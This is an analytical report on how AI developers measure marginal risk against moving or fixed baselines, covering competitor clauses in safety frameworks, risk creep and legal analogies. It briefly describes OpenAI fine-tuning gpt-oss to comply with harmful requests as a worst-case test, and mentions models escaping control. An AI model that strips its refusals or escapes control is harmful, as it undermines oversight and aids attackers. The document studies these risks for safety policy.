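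Outside testing by METR supports Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its staff. METR found the model particularly impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task where the model could measure its own success. But it was below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. METR concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced projects lasting several weeks. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

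Outsiders depend much more on Anthropic to judge the pace of progress, and the company redacts many of its early indicators from public reports. It plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access to its internal data. They could check how it estimates what progress would have been without AI. The doubling test depends on this estimate, which becomes harder to make with every model that helps to build the next.

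## Using other companies' models as the baseline

A developer can judge its own model against those that other companies already offer, rather than against a world without AI. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is easy to get, an attacker whom one company turns away can use that model instead, so the first company's restrictions prevent little harm. Its filters still refuse some legitimate biologists, its tighter security slows engineers down, and customers may leave for a less restrictive rival.

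Suppose novices have a 2% chance of completing a harmful task without AI, and a 10% chance with either a free, unprotected model or a company's new one. Against the older baseline of no AI, the new model adds 8 percentage points. But if they can all easily use the free model, even perfect safeguards on the new one would leave their chance at 10%. So a company that wants to know what its safeguards achieve has to consider what attackers would use instead.

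### OpenAI's open-weight release

OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor its users, and anyone can retrain it to stop refusing requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing could make gpt-oss do. The company trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then to perform as well as possible at biology and hacking.

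They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. These were the results on OpenAI's four biology tests:

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
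| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Significantly better | Worse |

On four further biology tests by SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed any simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

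The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not its rivals' models. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. The comparison with o3 also gave some assurance about total risk, so OpenAI was not relying only on the argument that other companies had released something equally dangerous.

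Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because developers can do little once an open-weight model is out. This is also a reason to worry more about total risk, since nobody can reverse a mistake. The baseline changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests don't include them. Once OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the next developer could add it to the baseline too. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

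### Clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards

By October 2025, at least six of 13 AI developers with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), lists the six as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

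OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of itself. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI still classifies its own model by comparing it with the tools of 2021, so the clause changes only how it responds to the classification.

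Requiring a developer to stay more protective than its rival slows a decline in safeguards but doesn't set a minimum. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of harmful requests and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. If every developer promised to stay more protective than the others, nobody could start the decline, but a single developer that hadn't made the promise could.

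OpenAI can also take other companies' models into account without invoking this clause. When its safety advisers decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. In describing that decision, the framework doesn't repeat the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead. The advisers rely on public evidence of other developers' safeguards, so they may miss protections kept secret.

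Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon looked for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Microsoft for including open-weight models in its baseline, because this makes its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. The same criticism applies to any baseline that moves as other companies release models. If the least careful developer accepts a 10% success rate among novices attempting a dangerous task, every other developer measures its own model's uplift from 10%.

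### How small increases add up

Suppose novices succeed at a harmful task 2% of the time before AI, and companies tolerate an increase of up to 5 percentage points. Five releases follow, each adding 3 points.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the level before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
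| Third | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Fifth | 17% | 3 points | 15 points |

Every release passes when the company compares it with its predecessor. The second release fails against the dated baseline, and by the fifth the increase is three times the limit. If 200 novices tried each year, the expected number of successes would rise from four to 34. This could happen even if five different companies each released one model and measured its own contribution accurately.

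A company can also pass the first test by taking smaller steps. If its new model would add 6 points, it can release a version that adds 3 and, a few months later, another that adds 3 more. A limit on relative increases doesn't prevent this. If each release can raise the success rate by up to 50%, five releases can take it from 2% to about 15%, with each step larger in absolute terms than the last.

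The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this problem "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies could limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of a given harm. That increase needs to be measured from a fixed starting date, or each new release will be allowed the full increase again.

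The dated baseline flags the danger at the second release, when safeguards can still help. If the second developer prevents attackers from getting any more from its model than they already get from the first, the success rate stays at 5%. If it releases the model unprotected, a third company's equally capable model will also add 6 points to the level before AI, and so fail the dated test too. That result correctly indicates a danger, but the third company can't remove it alone. Protecting its model may not save anyone, because attackers can use the second developer's model instead.

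In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen call baselines fixed at a date "pre-AI" and moving ones "post-AI". "Pre-AI" is slightly misleading, since their example is the technology of 2023, when people already had chatbots. They reviewed company policies and found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. If a developer reports that a model adds "3 points", readers therefore can't tell whether the total increase is 3 points or 15.

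They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. A developer could report, for example, that its model adds 3 points compared with the latest release and 9 compared with what people could do before AI. Preparing to reduce total risk is harder but matters more, because a company that only compares its model with the latest release has no point at which it must stop. Some of the preparation would have to involve governments, or the businesses and laboratories that attackers might target.

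### When weaker safeguards leave total risk unchanged

A company that wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the safeguards are in fact weaker, and that copying them wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and a company knows far less about a competitor's model than about its own. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities or keep some safeguards secret, so a company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate how dangerous a rival's model is and underestimate how well it is protected.

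Even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both.

The first two conditions can make a large difference. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, with a 10% chance of success if they use an unprotected model and 2% otherwise. A rival has released such a model, but only 40 of the 100 know about it and can run it. The other 60 use a popular chatbot that refuses to help. The expected number of successes is 4 + 1.2, or 5.2. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because the rival's model is already available, all 100 can get help and the expected number rises to 10.

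Williams and colleagues think switching models is probably easy in most cases, though moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model may require powerful computers and some technical skill. A company that announces it is relaxing its safeguards because of a dangerous rival model, as OpenAI's clause requires, may also alert some attackers to that model.

The third condition is the least likely to hold. Suppose an attack requires a plan and then laboratory work. One model gives a novice a 30% chance of producing a sound plan and a 10% chance of carrying it out, and another model gives 10% and 30%. Either model alone gives a 3% chance of success, but a novice who uses each for what it does best has a 9% chance. Two models with the same overall score can therefore be much more dangerous together than either is alone, and a company that tests only its own model won't detect the added risk.

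The argument is much weaker for accidents, because the number of people exposed matters. If a chatbot without proper safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000 through bad health advice, a rival with a million users harms ten people. A company with 50 million users that adopts the same low standard harms another 500, whether or not the rival exists. The risk of losing control of a model can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and Williams and colleagues point out that escaped systems might also make each other more dangerous.

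A moving baseline is therefore most defensible when the concern is deliberate misuse and attackers can already download a comparable model. The case is stronger because that model will remain available, since nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model. A hosted chatbot is different because a rival can improve its safeguards next week, and a company that had relaxed its own would then be the weak point. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify whether the company would then have to restore its safeguards.

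### The case against holding back alone

Defenders of moving baselines reply that a fixed standard can punish careful companies without protecting the public. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard from, say, 2023 could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fixed standard doesn't account for those changes.

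Anthropic made a broader version of the argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

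This argument is about the benefits of staying near the frontier as well as marginal risk. It could justify continuing to train models when a pause would hand the lead to someone worse, but it is a much weaker justification for removing a biology filter that a company has already built and can afford to run. It also depends on the company having a lot of influence over what others do. But a company with that much influence may also be speeding up its competitors, in which case its contribution to total risk isn't small. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

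Anthropic has put some procedural limits on this argument. If it considers industry-wide AI risk high, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose the risk anyway, it must explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This addresses Alaga and Chen's worry about reporting, but it doesn't stop the risk from growing.

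The policy also includes commitments that work in the other direction:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
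- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In the first two commitments, "highly capable" means the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The second also requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive company could release Anthropic from it. The third applies sooner and needs only one good example, so it is the most likely to have an effect.

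Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor failed to match them. It now starts with weaker commitments for future models and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects to lack information about competitors in many cases, and this uncertainty now favours not adding strong safeguards, whereas it used to favour keeping them.

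They first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. The old commitment to pause already had an escape clause, and they doubted that Anthropic would have paused. A company that must pause when it reaches a threshold also has a reason to deny reaching it. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added more public reporting. However, they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. This follows from Anthropic's own reasoning, since a rule that binds everyone would remove its main objection to strict safeguards.

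### Railways, computers and model weights

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. The GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. Suppose the best existing signalling system would lead to four deaths a decade on a certain line. If a new system reduces this to two, the next system must meet that standard, so the baseline moves towards greater safety.

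The AI clauses can instead lower the standard of safety, because they compare a company with its less careful competitors. New rail signalling also usually replaces the old, whereas a new AI model is used alongside existing ones. An AI version of the rail rule would compare each model with the best-protected model of similar ability. Anthropic's promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards comes close but is weaker, because it depends on cost and doesn't require the company to wait.

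Other industries set absolute limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. One airline's poor safety record doesn't raise that limit for anyone else. AI companies can't yet estimate risk nearly as precisely, so there is good reason to compare their models with other companies' models, but that doesn't justify choosing the least careful company as the baseline.

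US export controls on computers are a better precedent for a baseline that rises with common technology. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries including China and Russia. As ordinary computers became faster, presidents repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 190,000 million in 2002. Controlling machines that buyers could easily get elsewhere would have burdened manufacturers and achieved little. But wider availability did not make these computers less useful for designing weapons. The government, rather than manufacturers, decided when to stop controlling a capability it could no longer contain.

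In January 2025 the US Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to AI in a rule on exports of model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The rule covered the most powerful closed models but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. A developer anywhere in the world could have loosened US controls by releasing a better open-weight model, because the exemption would have grown automatically. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

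Such an exemption makes some sense for theft and export, because a foreign government that can download a better model gains little from a weaker one, unless the weaker one is good at something the other is not. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept comparisons with open models for security measures such as protection against theft. They think it is less clear whether a developer may use the same comparison to justify weaker protection against harmful uses.

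### Whether "others do it too" would work in court

A developer that weakened its safeguards because a rival had done so might have to defend that decision in a negligence case. Common practice alone would be a weak defence, because a whole industry can be careless, as the court held about tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. A better defence would be that the weakened safeguards did not cause the harm, because the attacker would otherwise have used the rival's model.

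Williams and colleagues test this argument with the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have become ill even if it had protected him, because the other four would still have exposed him. He therefore loses every claim if the court asks, for each company separately, whether he would have escaped the disease but for its carelessness, even though the companies together plainly caused his illness.

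Some courts depart from this test when several defendants have contributed to a harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed workers with mesothelioma to recover from employers who had materially increased their risk, even though nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The problem in that case was missing evidence, whereas in the five-mine example everyone knows what happened but there are too many causes. Both show that judges may refuse to let careless defendants avoid liability by blaming one another.

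If an attacker used two companies' AI models together, the case would resemble the mines. If the attacker used only one, its developer could be in a worse position than a mine, because it would be relying on a prediction about what he would have done otherwise, and would need evidence that he knew of the other model and could have used it. But a claimant could also find it harder to succeed against a developer than against a mine, because the attacker's own crime may break the chain of causation between the developer's decision and the harm.

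The developer would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had identified the risk, built safeguards against it and then weakened them. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, and the announcement would give a claimant a dated record of the decision, though a company that made the change secretly would probably look worse.

Other companies' models matter to some extent under the Hand formula, because it counts only the losses that a precaution would prevent. In the earlier example with 100 attackers, keeping the popular chatbot's safeguards prevents 4.8 successful attacks. If each attack would cost victims $10 million, the developer should keep the safeguards if they cost less than $48 million. If all 100 attackers could easily use the rival's model, the safeguards would prevent nothing, and the developer could drop them without being careless under the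 formula. Its defence would therefore depend on the evidence it had about attackers when it dropped the safeguards, and a competitor's lower standards would not provide that evidence.
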